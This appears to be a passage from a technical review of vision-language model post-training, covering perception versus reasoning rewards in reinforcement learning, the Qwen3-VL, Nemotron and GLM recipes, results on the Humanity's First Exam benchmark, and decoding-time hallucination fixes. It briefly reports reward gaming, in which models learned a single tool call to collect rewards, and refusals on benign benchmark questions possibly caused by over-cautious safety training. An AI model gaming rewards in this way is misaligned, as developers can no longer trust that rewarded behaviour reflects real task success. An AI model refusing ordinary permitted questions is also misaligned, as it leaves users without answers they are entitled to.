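reward = α × (1 if the transcription is correct) + (1 − α) × (1 if the puzzle is solved)

In the example with eight attempts, suppose both successful attempts and one failed attempt read the grid correctly. With α at 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and five zeros. The failed attempt with the correct reading now has an advantage of +0.44 instead of −0.58. Its faulty deductions get the same advantage, so they become more probable too. This may be one reason a large α weakened reasoning in the experiments.

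| Reinforcement learning | Graph colouring, Qwen3-VL | Graph colouring, InternVL3.5 | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL | Sudoku, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.2% | 15.8% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| Reward for solutions only | 18.8% | 20.6% | 50.6% | 40.2% |
| Best reward with α above 0 | 22.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 38.6% |

Adding the perception reward helped in three of the four settings. Five repeats of one Sudoku setting averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. On Sudoku, plain GRPO also brought much larger gains than adding the perception reward did.

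Real images seldom come with a correct transcription, so Wu and colleagues looked for substitutes. The similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the model's transcription barely correlated with correct perception (at most 0.08). Having the model solve the puzzle again from its transcription alone gave a correlation of 0.32 to 0.47 for one attempt and 0.66 to 0.71 for the average of four. Using a transcription by Gemini 3 Flash worked best, at 0.72 to 0.96. With Gemini's transcriptions as the answer key, Qwen3-VL reached 21.0% accuracy on graph colouring, compared with 22.4% with the correct transcriptions and 18.8% without a perception reward.

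Both remedies also helped on real images, though less. NGDiff raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 61.2% to 64.5% on HallusionBench, which tests for language bias and visual illusions, and from 22.6% to 23.9% on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. It made no difference on the image-heavy parts of the maths benchmark MathVerse. In reinforcement learning, a larger Qwen3-VL judged whether the model's description of the image was accurate and sufficient for the question. This added 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro, but HallusionBench, the most concerned with hallucination of the three, showed no improvement.

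### FrozenLake: better use of the same visual information

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (October 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues traced where in the model the visual improvement takes place. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to play games from images. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice without falling into holes, and the model gets a reward for reaching the goal. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% over 150 training steps. It also improved in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes (13.5% to 80.4%), and in a card game that requires arithmetic (1.6% to 81.3%).

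A model could play better without interpreting the images any better, so Zhang and colleagues also asked it questions about still images, such as how many holes a map has. The training never rewarded these answers, yet their accuracy rose by up to 11 percentage points.

For comparison, they used SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment. This matches the 16 games at each of the 150 steps of reinforcement learning, although the model played each of those eight times. SFT didn't improve the answers about still images, possibly for a reason that has little to do with perception. The reasoning in the expert games came from templates, and a model that has learned a rigid format may do badly on differently worded questions, as happened when LLaVA was trained on short answers.

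To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal vectors. On FrozenLake maps, the accuracy of a probe on the vision encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout training. A probe on the middle of the language model rose from 80.6% to 91.7%, and one on its last layer from 80.6% to 85.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the same pattern, with its encoder probe going from 72.2% to 71.1% and its middle-layer probe from 78.9% to 85.0%. The accuracy of the model's own answers rose from 42.2% to 51.9%.

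Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only 28.9% of the hole-counting questions correctly, although a probe on its middle layer could predict 80.6% of the answers. The probe had the advantage of training on 720 labelled maps, but the gap still suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed and used it poorly.

The flat encoder result shows only that hole counts didn't become easier to read from the encoder's output. The encoder may still have changed in other ways, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The language model gets all its visual information from the encoder, yet probes on the language model's layers were more accurate than the encoder probe, so the encoder must have contained information that its probe couldn't extract.

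Reinforcement learning also shifted the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Over training, the attention an image token received rose from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average per token, while the figure for text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66. Because the shift is so small, Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention matters by changing it directly. They added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the second half of the untrained model's layers. Accuracy on hole counting rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, or nine more correct answers on 180 maps, but on card values the model gained only two correct answers out of 180. Boosting text tokens instead lowered hole-counting accuracy to 23.3%. More attention to the image evidently helps, but it probably accounts for only part of what the model learned.

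### Swapping layers between models

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, reached a similar conclusion for models trained on maths. They took three published training recipes and, for each, built hybrid models by combining early, middle and late layers from the version after SFT and the version after reinforcement learning.

They scored three abilities. The reasoning score uses maths problems in text. The vision score counts questions that a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. The third score, for carrying visual information into reasoning, requires a correct answer both from the image and from a written description of it.

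Hybrids with early layers from the SFT version and the rest from the reinforcement-learning version scored 1 to 4 points higher than the SFT version on reasoning and 3 to 5 points higher on using visual information in reasoning. Their vision scores fell by 5 and 7 points for two recipes and rose by 2 for the third. Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects on the complete models' vision scores, which went from 47 to 42, from 44 to 50, and from 40 to 35. A lower vision score doesn't necessarily mean worse perception, because a model that gets better at guessing the answer from the question alone also loses points on this measure.

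Li and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning increased attention from the reasoning to the image, mainly in the later layers. They argue that changes to the middle and late layers are necessary for the gains, but their freezing experiment provides limited support for this. When they kept the late layers fixed during training, the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, as in ordinary training, and the score for using visual information rose from 21 to 27 instead of 29. Freezing the middle layers lowered the vision score from 34 to 25 but produced a higher reasoning score (38) than ordinary training.

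### Copying attention from the best attempt

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, estimated whether perception or reasoning limited each model more on each benchmark. For questions that a model got wrong, they gave it a stronger model's description of the image and counted how many errors this fixed. They also did the reverse, giving the weaker model's description to the stronger model. The results often contradicted a benchmark's reputation. On MathVista, for example, a test of mathematical reasoning, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning did for all four models they examined.

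Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains where more of the errors were perceptual. With plain GRPO, Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 13.5% to 18.1% on the maths benchmark MATH-Vision but fell from 22.7% to 21.3% on PerceptionBench, which tests basic visual skills. The 4B version gained 6.8 points on MATH-Vision and 0.9 on PerceptionBench.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem as in the Sudoku example: a model can look at the right part of the image, but the attempt still gets a negative advantage because of its reasoning. Their method, GRAD, adds a term that pulls the visual attention of below-average attempts towards that of the best attempt in the same group. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 46.5 to 49.4 for the 2B model and from 57.0 to 59.5 for the 4B model. On PerceptionBench, GRAD scored 24.4% with the 2B model and 27.9% with the 4B model, but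 Vision-SR1, an earlier method that rewards accurate descriptions, scored 29.1% with the 4B model. GRAD also relies on the model having looked in the right place in the best attempt, and a model can reach a correct answer by guessing.

### Training that did improve perception

In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correctly answering questions about visible details, rather than for solving puzzles or games. A text model wrote the questions from detailed human captions of about 15,000 images. The researchers kept only the questions that a VLM answered wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption, so the difficulty had to lie in perception. The models trained first on these questions, then on maths in text, and finally on maths with images.

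A second version used SFT on captions in the first stage and kept the later stages the same. The table shows average accuracy on four perception benchmarks, including POPE, and four visual maths benchmarks.

| Model | First stage | Perception | Visual maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No further training | 76.3% | 37.0% |
| | SFT on captions | 75.7% | 37.0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 77.2% | 42.3% |
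| Qwen3-VL-8B | No further training | 79.2% | 45.2% |
| | SFT on captions | 79.2% | 51.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 51.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved perception by about one point over the original models, while SFT on captions left it unchanged or slightly worse. We can't tell how much of this lead comes from the method and how much from the data, because only reinforcement learning used the filtered questions, which were chosen for being visually difficult. POPE accuracy barely changed, going from 86.7% to 86.8% for the older model and from 88.1% to 87.9% for the newer one.

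Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, controlled the data better. They trained one copy of each model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs and another to imitate the preferred answers from the same pairs. In one comparison, the DPO copy scored 4.2 points higher on reading text and charts and 2.4 points higher on other visual tasks, while scores on knowledge questions were nearly equal. The DPO copy still had more information to learn from, because only its training used the rejected answers.

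They then detached the vision encoders and trained simple classifiers on their output. In two comparisons, the encoder from the DPO model was about two percentage points more accurate than the one from the SFT model at recognizing objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. GRPO had a similar lead over SFT (53.9% against 52.0%).

The improved encoders also helped new models. A new VLM averaged 52.4% on 16 benchmarks with the original SigLIP 2 encoder. The average rose to 54.6% with an encoder that had already been trained as part of a VLM, first on 3 million examples and then with SFT on the 20,000 pairs. Using DPO instead of SFT in the last step raised it to 55.6%, so most of the gain came from training the encoder together with a language model.

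### What the studies reward and what they measure

| Source | What earned the reward or preference | Measure of perception | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (puzzles) | Solving the puzzle | Exact transcription | Model before reinforcement learning | Higher, but less than for reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Success in the game | Questions about still images | Model before reinforcement learning | Up to 11 points higher |
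| Zhang and colleagues | Success in the game | Probe on the encoder | Model before reinforcement learning | Roughly none |
| Li and colleagues | Correct final answers | Correct only with the image | SFT version | −5, +6 and −5 points |
| *From Seeing to Thinking* | Correct answers about visible details | Four perception benchmarks | SFT on captions | +1.6 and +1.2 points |
| Song and colleagues | Being the preferred answer | Object recognition by the encoder | SFT on the same pairs | About +2 points |

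The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Reinforcement learning can improve perception more than SFT does, even if it improves reasoning more than perception. It can also lead SFT because SFT makes the model worse. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, SFT lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score, which accounts for over a third of reinforcement learning's 1.6-point lead.

The findings about the encoder are compatible for a similar reason. Song and colleagues compared encoders after two kinds of training, while Zhang and colleagues compared one encoder before and after training. They also used different tasks. An encoder may have little to learn from simple game screens, and a probe that counts holes wouldn't detect a better representation of dogs or furniture.

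The choice of reward seems to explain much of the rest. A model asked the colour of a sign nearly always loses the reward if it misreads the image, whereas in Sudoku a correct reading is rewarded only if a long deduction also succeeds. The same algorithm therefore gives a much clearer signal about perception on the sign question. Preference pairs also vary in how much they teach about perception. Bunny learned as much from its pairs without the images as with them, so the visual gains that Song and colleagues found with DPO probably depend on pairs in which the image matters more.

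### Longer reasoning and hallucination

Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, and the longer text gives language bias more opportunity to affect the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models consistently hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench. They also paid less attention to the image, and that attention fell further as their reasoning grew longer.

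To separate the effect of length from other differences between models, Liu and colleagues varied how much the same model wrote, for example by shifting its internal vectors towards those of long or short answers. Accuracy typically rose with length at first and then fell. Longer reasoning helped on MathVista, while MMHal-Bench scores peaked at short or moderate lengths. Keeping answers as short as possible would be a mistake for these models, because skipping the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both kinds of task.

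The type of training also seemed to matter. On the perception half of the team's own benchmark, the four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62% accuracy with answers of about 120 tokens. The two that first had SFT on reasoning examples averaged 57% with about 175 tokens. In one case, a model with SFT reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion that a shoe was already tied, while a model trained only with reinforcement learning answered briefly and correctly. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six models trained on different data.

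The drop in attention may be compatible with the increases that Zhang and Li found in 2026. Li compared models after reinforcement learning with models after SFT, so SFT on long reasoning may reduce attention to the image and reinforcement learning may then restore some of it. Zhang's model wrote at most 200 tokens per turn in FrozenLake, too few for attention to fade much.

Newer work suggests that poor perception can also cause long reasoning. In an example from *From Seeing to Thinking*, a model assigns the side of length 73 in a geometry figure to the wrong angle. It checks the image several times, misreads it the same way each time, and keeps writing because its results are inconsistent. Extra text adds no visual evidence, so it can't correct such an error unless the model reads the image differently on a later attempt.

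The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three visual maths datasets, and it attributed 86.9% of them to perception. People agreed with 33 of 40 of its judgements. Training in stages, with perception first, made answers on the validation set 20.8% shorter than training on all the data at once (445 tokens against 562), and average accuracy on visual maths was higher (51.1% against 49.6%). However, the vision encoder was trainable only in the staged version, so the order of the stages may not fully explain these differences. Perception errors also remained common, falling on 3,044 questions from 857 before training to 805 with mixed training and 781 with staged training.

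## Qwen3-VL and Humanity's First Exam: how a current model is trained and what such models still miss

The Sudoku and FrozenLake experiments each trained a small model on one kind of task, but training a general-purpose VLM requires combining dozens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba did this for a family of open models with 2 to 235 billion parameters.

Qwen3-VL has the same three parts as LLaVA but much more pre-training. Alibaba trained all three parts together on about two trillion tokens of images, video and text, whereas LLaVA's first stage updated only the projector. Post-training consists of instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning.

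### Instruction tuning and distillation

The instruction data contain about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. This is far fewer than FineVision's 24 million, partly because Alibaba puts much of the practice material into pre-training, including more than 60 million school and university exercises.

Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, discards requests whose answers are hard to verify. Reward models built from the same generation then score each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For questions about images, the scoring emphasizes whether the answer interprets the image correctly. This should remove some of the kind of false content that text-only GPT-4 wrote into LLaVA's data, but only where the reward model can detect the error.

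Alibaba makes two versions of each Qwen3-VL model. The "instruct" version answers directly, and the "thinking" version writes out its reasoning first. The thinking version learns this from long worked solutions, about half of which involve images. For maths problems with images, the team discarded any that a text model could solve without the picture. This addresses a fault that Ahmed and colleagues measured in existing data, where many questions don't need the image. But the report describes the filter only for maths.

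In the distillation stage, smaller student models learn from a stronger teacher model. Each student first learns to imitate the teacher's answers, as in instruction tuning. It then generates its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, and it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from a single correct token.

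This text-only stage is meant to improve reasoning, and Alibaba's team reports that it does so on image tasks too. That is plausible given the gains Han and colleagues found from "blind" training, but training without images can't directly correct a misread clock or a wrong count.

### Reinforcement learning with rules and with judges

The first round of reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and grounding (locating a described object in the image). A rule or a program checks every answer. The algorithm, SAPO, is similar to GRPO but limits each update more smoothly.

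Only about 30,000 questions remain after filtering. The team had an early version of the largest model answer each image question 16 times and dropped the questions it never got right. For each model in training, they also dropped questions with a pass rate above 90%, which for 16 attempts means 15 or 16 correct. Questions that a model always or never solves give GRPO no training signal, so dropping them saves computation. A small model may still fail every attempt at some of the remaining questions, because the team used the largest model to identify the impossible ones.

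The second round, general reinforcement learning, covers everyday uses such as answering questions about photos, captioning, reading documents and telling the time from a clock. It rewards the model for following instructions exactly, for example on length or format, and for giving open-ended answers that are helpful, accurate and suitably written.

Alibaba's team also uses this round to correct errors introduced by instruction tuning, which they say leaves the model with "strong but flawed knowledge priors", or a learned bias toward certain answers. They train it on checkable tasks where the expected answer is wrong, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clocks. If a picture showed a dog with five legs, for example, a model that answered "four" out of habit would get no reward, so it could improve only by using the image. This reward targets language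 bias more directly than any other in the recipe.

Other faults, such as switching languages mid-answer or repeating text, are too rare for ordinary training to correct efficiently, so the team collected prompts that tend to trigger them and penalized the faults in the model's answers.

When an answer can't be graded by a rule, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 scores it against a reference answer. Qwen3 takes only text, so like the GPT-4 judge of MMHal-Bench, it can't check details missing from the reference. Qwen2.5-VL can look at the image, but its predecessor did badly on VL-RewardBench's hard hallucination pairs, although it had no reference answer there.

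The models also learn to use tools while examining an image. This training has separate instruction data and reinforcement learning, which at first rewarded correct final answers and sensible interpretation of the tool's output. In early experiments, models learned to make a single tool call whatever the task, because that was enough to earn both rewards. The team then added a third reward, which compares the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimates for each task. This discourages the shortcut but doesn't measure whether each call was useful.

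### Recipes from NVIDIA and Z.ai

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that also takes audio, in similar detail. The model's preference stage combines DPO with a second loss that classifies individual answers as good or bad. For image questions, the labels record whether an answer was correct rather than which answer people preferred. RLHF-style feedback appears only in text-only rounds.

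The image round of reinforcement learning uses about 74,000 questions, and rules check all the answers. Roughly 28,000 questions concern charts, documents and other images with text, 19,000 concern maths and science, and 12,000 concern games and puzzles. Only about 8,000 are general questions about things like attributes and spatial relations. In the remaining 7,000, the model must choose where to click on a screenshot, and its reward falls gradually with distance from the target.

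NVIDIA also trains its model to abstain, using questions that can't be answered from the image or that come with the wrong image. These make up about 4,000 of the 120,000 prompts in a later round that mixes images, video and audio. They are probably the closest equivalent in a released model to the training that Ahmed and colleagues proposed, although NVIDIA doesn't pair them with the same question about a valid image. Alibaba's description of post-training doesn't mention such questions.

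*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, reports the gains from reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task at once. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, scores rose by 4.8% on locating objects, 4.2% on reading text and 7.7% on understanding charts, but only 1.8% on science and maths tests. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, reasoning improved more than perception. The difference may come from the rewards, because Z.ai's tasks include perception as well as reasoning. The model may also have had less room to improve in maths after instruction tuning.

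None of these gains measures invented content in free descriptions. Z.ai's team also found that skills left out of reinforcement learning sometimes declined, especially those least like the trained tasks. A developer who wants accurate descriptions may therefore have to reward them specifically.

The NVIDIA and Alibaba reports both allow a comparison between answering directly and reasoning first. For Qwen3-VL, the table compares the two versions of the 235-billion-parameter model, which were trained differently. For Nemotron, it compares one model with reasoning switched off and on.

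| Test | Qwen3-VL, direct | Qwen3-VL, reasoning | Nemotron, direct | Nemotron, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 55.2 | 70.8 |
| MathVista (maths) | 84.9 | 85.8 | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 91.9 | 92.1 | 80.6 | 90.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 92.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 86.6 |

Reasoning helped both models with academic questions and maths but made both worse at reading text. It also helped Qwen3-VL on HallusionBench, where the thinking version scored 66.7 and the instruct version 63.2. A second look may help more with questions about illusions and false expectations than with plain reading.

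### Is RLHF standard practice?

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that as of March 2025, a year and a half after LLaVA-RLHF, the leading VLMs had rarely gone through RLHF or DPO and typically stopped at instruction tuning. The survey mentions exceptions, including Qwen2.5-VL, which had a DPO stage.

Reinforcement learning has since become common, in smaller projects as well as in Qwen3-VL, Nemotron and GLM-5V-Turbo. *VIVAS* (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning for perception, reasoning and general questions, and training in *LoopVL* (2026) ends with a round of visual reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces the shift from instruction tuning to preference training, then to reinforcement learning for reasoning. These examples come from developers who chose to publish, so they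 don't establish what every developer does.

Human preference plays a smaller part in this training than the spread of reinforcement learning might suggest. Most of the rewards described above come from a rule or from a model that compares the answer with a reference. Alibaba names human preferences as a goal of general reinforcement learning but doesn't describe people comparing answers. Some models still use RLHF in the narrower sense of training on human comparisons. The 2026 survey lists ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, which combines it with rewards from automatic checks. For vision-language models, instruction tuning is standard, reinforcement learning is close to standard, and training on human comparisons is one option among several.

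Instruction tuning also still uses far more data than reinforcement learning. *LoopVL* reports 16.8 billion tokens for instruction tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning, a ratio of about 2,800 to 1. Reinforcement learning gets more out of each question because the model answers it several times, but it can cover only a small part of what users might ask.

For their leading closed models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published comparable accounts of how many image examples they use, how they filter them, which visual errors they reward or penalize, or whether their judges are given the image. Outsiders can test the finished models but can't trace a visual error to a training stage.

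### Questions that most people can answer in a minute

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, is the most recent broad test of this kind. It tests 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions, but does not include Qwen3-VL.

The 228 text-only questions involve tasks such as sorting a list, editing a string of letters or following an awkward formatting rule. The other 316 include an image and require the model to count objects, name colours, read text or charts, follow arrows or judge where things are. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

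The questions come in families of four that test the same skill, so a model that solves one by luck is unlikely to solve all four. In the family with the neon sign, the other three questions use different pictures and ask about the second letter of each word, the vowels, or the second consonant.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models can get wrong. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to fail each original question at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried the question without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. People typically took one minute to answer an image question.

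"Easy for people" therefore means that most people get a question right, though some may still get it wrong. On the original questions in the final set, 90.8% of people's individual answers were correct, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. People did better on images than on logic or arithmetic, while the models did worse on images, so the exam is better evidence that people and models make different kinds of errors than that people do better overall.

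### Right once, or right every time

Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in total, would all be correct:

score for one question = ways to choose 4 correct attempts ÷ ways to choose any 4 of the 6 attempts

family score = product of the four question scores

Suppose a model attempts each of the family's four questions six times and gets only one answer wrong, on the fourth question. Of the 15 ways to choose four attempts at that question, 5 include only correct answers, so the question scores 5/15, or 33%. The other three questions score 100%, so the family also scores 33%, even though the model got 23 of its 24 answers (96%) right.

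The table shows the five best models, the best Claude model and the weakest model in the test. The last two columns give the family scores for maths and symbol tasks, which are text-based apart from a few images, and for purely visual tasks.

| Model | Correct on one try | Family score | Maths and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
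| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models average 97% on one try and 86% on the family score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If errors fell at random, 97% accuracy would give a family score of about 60%. The actual score is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, which a model gets wrong repeatedly.

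This clustering casts some doubt on Kelly and colleagues' main conclusion that top models rarely fail because they lack the ability. They point out that nearly every model gets at least one of 16 attempts right in every family. But the correct attempt may be on a different question, with a different picture, from the ones it failed. When GPT-6.2 Astra gets four tries at the same question, its chance of answering correctly at least once is 97.9%, compared with 97.8% for one try. Retrying hardly helps, so the remaining failures look like a stable inability to read certain images.

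Other models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model never got right, and the other half came from questions it got right only sometimes.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same pictures. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in that family produced 11 failures combined. The researchers had checked this family for ambiguity, so the picture probably contains something that current models generally misread.

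### Perception errors and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was close, either off by one or with a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a part in 16%.

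Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, although it was also one of the models tested. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, its labels matched in 84% of cases and gave almost the same share for perception (72%). The total covers all 18 models, so the weaker ones, which made most of the errors, affect it more than the leaders do.

Answering from expectation was less common. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That figure may understate language bias on image questions, because a judge can't easily tell from a wrong count whether the model misperceived the objects or guessed a typical number.

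Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 18 models at low and high reasoning effort. On average across the models, higher effort raised scores by 28.5 points on tasks with strict constraints, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects and 2.0 on arrows and pointers. With higher effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks and from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

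The effect of more reasoning effort on vision scores varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7%, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. With 51 visual families, each of these scores is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the fall could be partly chance. A little reasoning seems to help. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with reasoning switched off, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. This resembles the earlier finding that accuracy on perception tests peaks at short or moderate reasoning lengths.

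Few of the wrong answers included a warning, and models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of them. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so users can't yet treat hedging by Anthropic's models as a sign of error.

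### What the exam can say about post-training

The exam tests finished models, so each score reflects everything that went into them, from the encoder and image resolution to pre-training data and rewards. After all their training, the leading models still make errors that most people would avoid. The exam can't show how post-training affected those errors, since a model might have made many more before that stage, or fewer.

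Progress between versions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the visual families and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Both appeared after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the choice of questions didn't favour either. An improvement this large suggests that these errors aren't a fixed limit of current VLMs, but we can't tell from the scores what Anthropic changed.

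Some failures don't reflect a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. Over-cautious safety training could cause the refusals, but so could a separate filter, because the exam counts any answer the provider blocks as a refusal.

The selection of questions also limits what the scores mean for ordinary use, because the questions are hard by design and most of the images come from a Gemini image generator instead of a camera. A Gemini model also graded the answers, though this doesn't seem to have favoured Google, as OpenAI's models scored highest on image questions. The exam asks for short answers with one correct solution, so it doesn't measure how often a model's long descriptions mention objects, such as a cup, that aren't in the image.

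Models took the exam without tools, although Alibaba trains Qwen3-VL to use them. On HRBench8K, a test with very large images, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL scored 82.4% with tools, and the thinking version scored 76.6% without them. Tools might therefore correct some of the near misses in counting and reading, although the two versions were also trained differently.

Measuring what post-training contributes requires giving the same questions to one model before and after each stage. Kelly and colleagues have released 112 of their questions, so developers who have intermediate versions of their own models could run this comparison now.

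## Visual contrastive decoding: correcting answers without training, and why training prevails

All the methods so far change a model by training it. Training-free methods change the model's answers during generation or edit the model directly, so they need no reward and few or no new examples. Researchers usually compare new training-free methods with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which dates from late 2023.

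### Subtracting the predictions for a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, begin with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added random noise to the image, the model became less likely to answer "black" and came to favour "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also hallucinated more objects that are common in COCO or often appear beside the objects in the picture. A model's predictions for a noisy copy therefore show roughly what it would answer from learned associations rather than the image, and visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts them from its predictions for the original.

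At each step the model runs twice, once with the photo and once with the noisy copy. Each run gives every token a score (a logit), which the software would normally convert directly into probabilities. VCD first combines the two scores:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the photo − α × score with the noisy copy

Leng and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the model is about to name the banana's colour and gives these scores:

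| Word | Photo | Noisy copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 |
| "black" | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

If these are the only candidates, the photo alone gives "yellow" a probability of 62%. After the subtraction, "black" has a probability of 73%. The subtraction doesn't raise the score for "yellow" because the model scores it just as high without a clear view of the banana.

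The subtraction can also promote nonsense words. One that scores −2 with the photo and −8 with the noisy copy gets a new score of 4.0, the same as "black". VCD therefore removes every token whose probability with the photo is below a fraction β of the most probable token's. With β at 0.1, the cut-off here is 6.2%, so the nonsense word, at about 0.4%, is removed.

Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE. Their choice of baseline mattered a great deal. They used direct sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability.

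### OPERA and changes inside the model

*OPERA* (2023) builds on the observation that when a model hallucinates, it tends to rely on a few "summary" tokens in the text it has already written and give little weight to the image tokens. OPERA penalizes candidate continuations that show this attention pattern, and if the pattern persists, it goes back and chooses different words. This makes it slow. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 7.1 times the normal time per token for OPERA and 2.0 times for VCD.

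Many newer methods intervene inside the model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works, mostly on text models. Of these, 48 concern internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, though this concentration partly reflects Huang's own interest in such methods.

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, locate the problem in the feed-forward part of certain layers, which processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from other tokens. They examined 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which LLaVA-1.5-7B got 40 right and 10 wrong. Attention pushed towards the correct answer in both groups. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 pushed towards it in the 40 and away from it in the 10. FADE therefore shrinks the feed-forward output:

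layer output = result after attention + (1 − α) × feed-forward output

For POPE, they set α to 0.6 in layer 18 only. The diagnosis is less specific than it sounds, because some part of the model must contribute to the errors in any set of wrong answers. The same layers also helped with the 40 correct answers, so damping them also removes useful information. The effect on LLaVA-1.5 captioning was small. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 80.6% to 78.7%.

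Cheng and colleagues blame attention instead. They split the output of each attention head, one of several that run in parallel in a layer, into a part that comes from image tokens and a part that comes from text tokens. A gradient calculation estimates whether each part raises or lowers the score of the word the model is about to write. Where the text part raises the score and the image part lowers it, their method, CRG, cuts the text part by at least half in the heads that rely most on text. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. The share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 77%, so the improvement evidently didn't come from naming fewer objects, which sets CRG apart from many trained and untrained methods.

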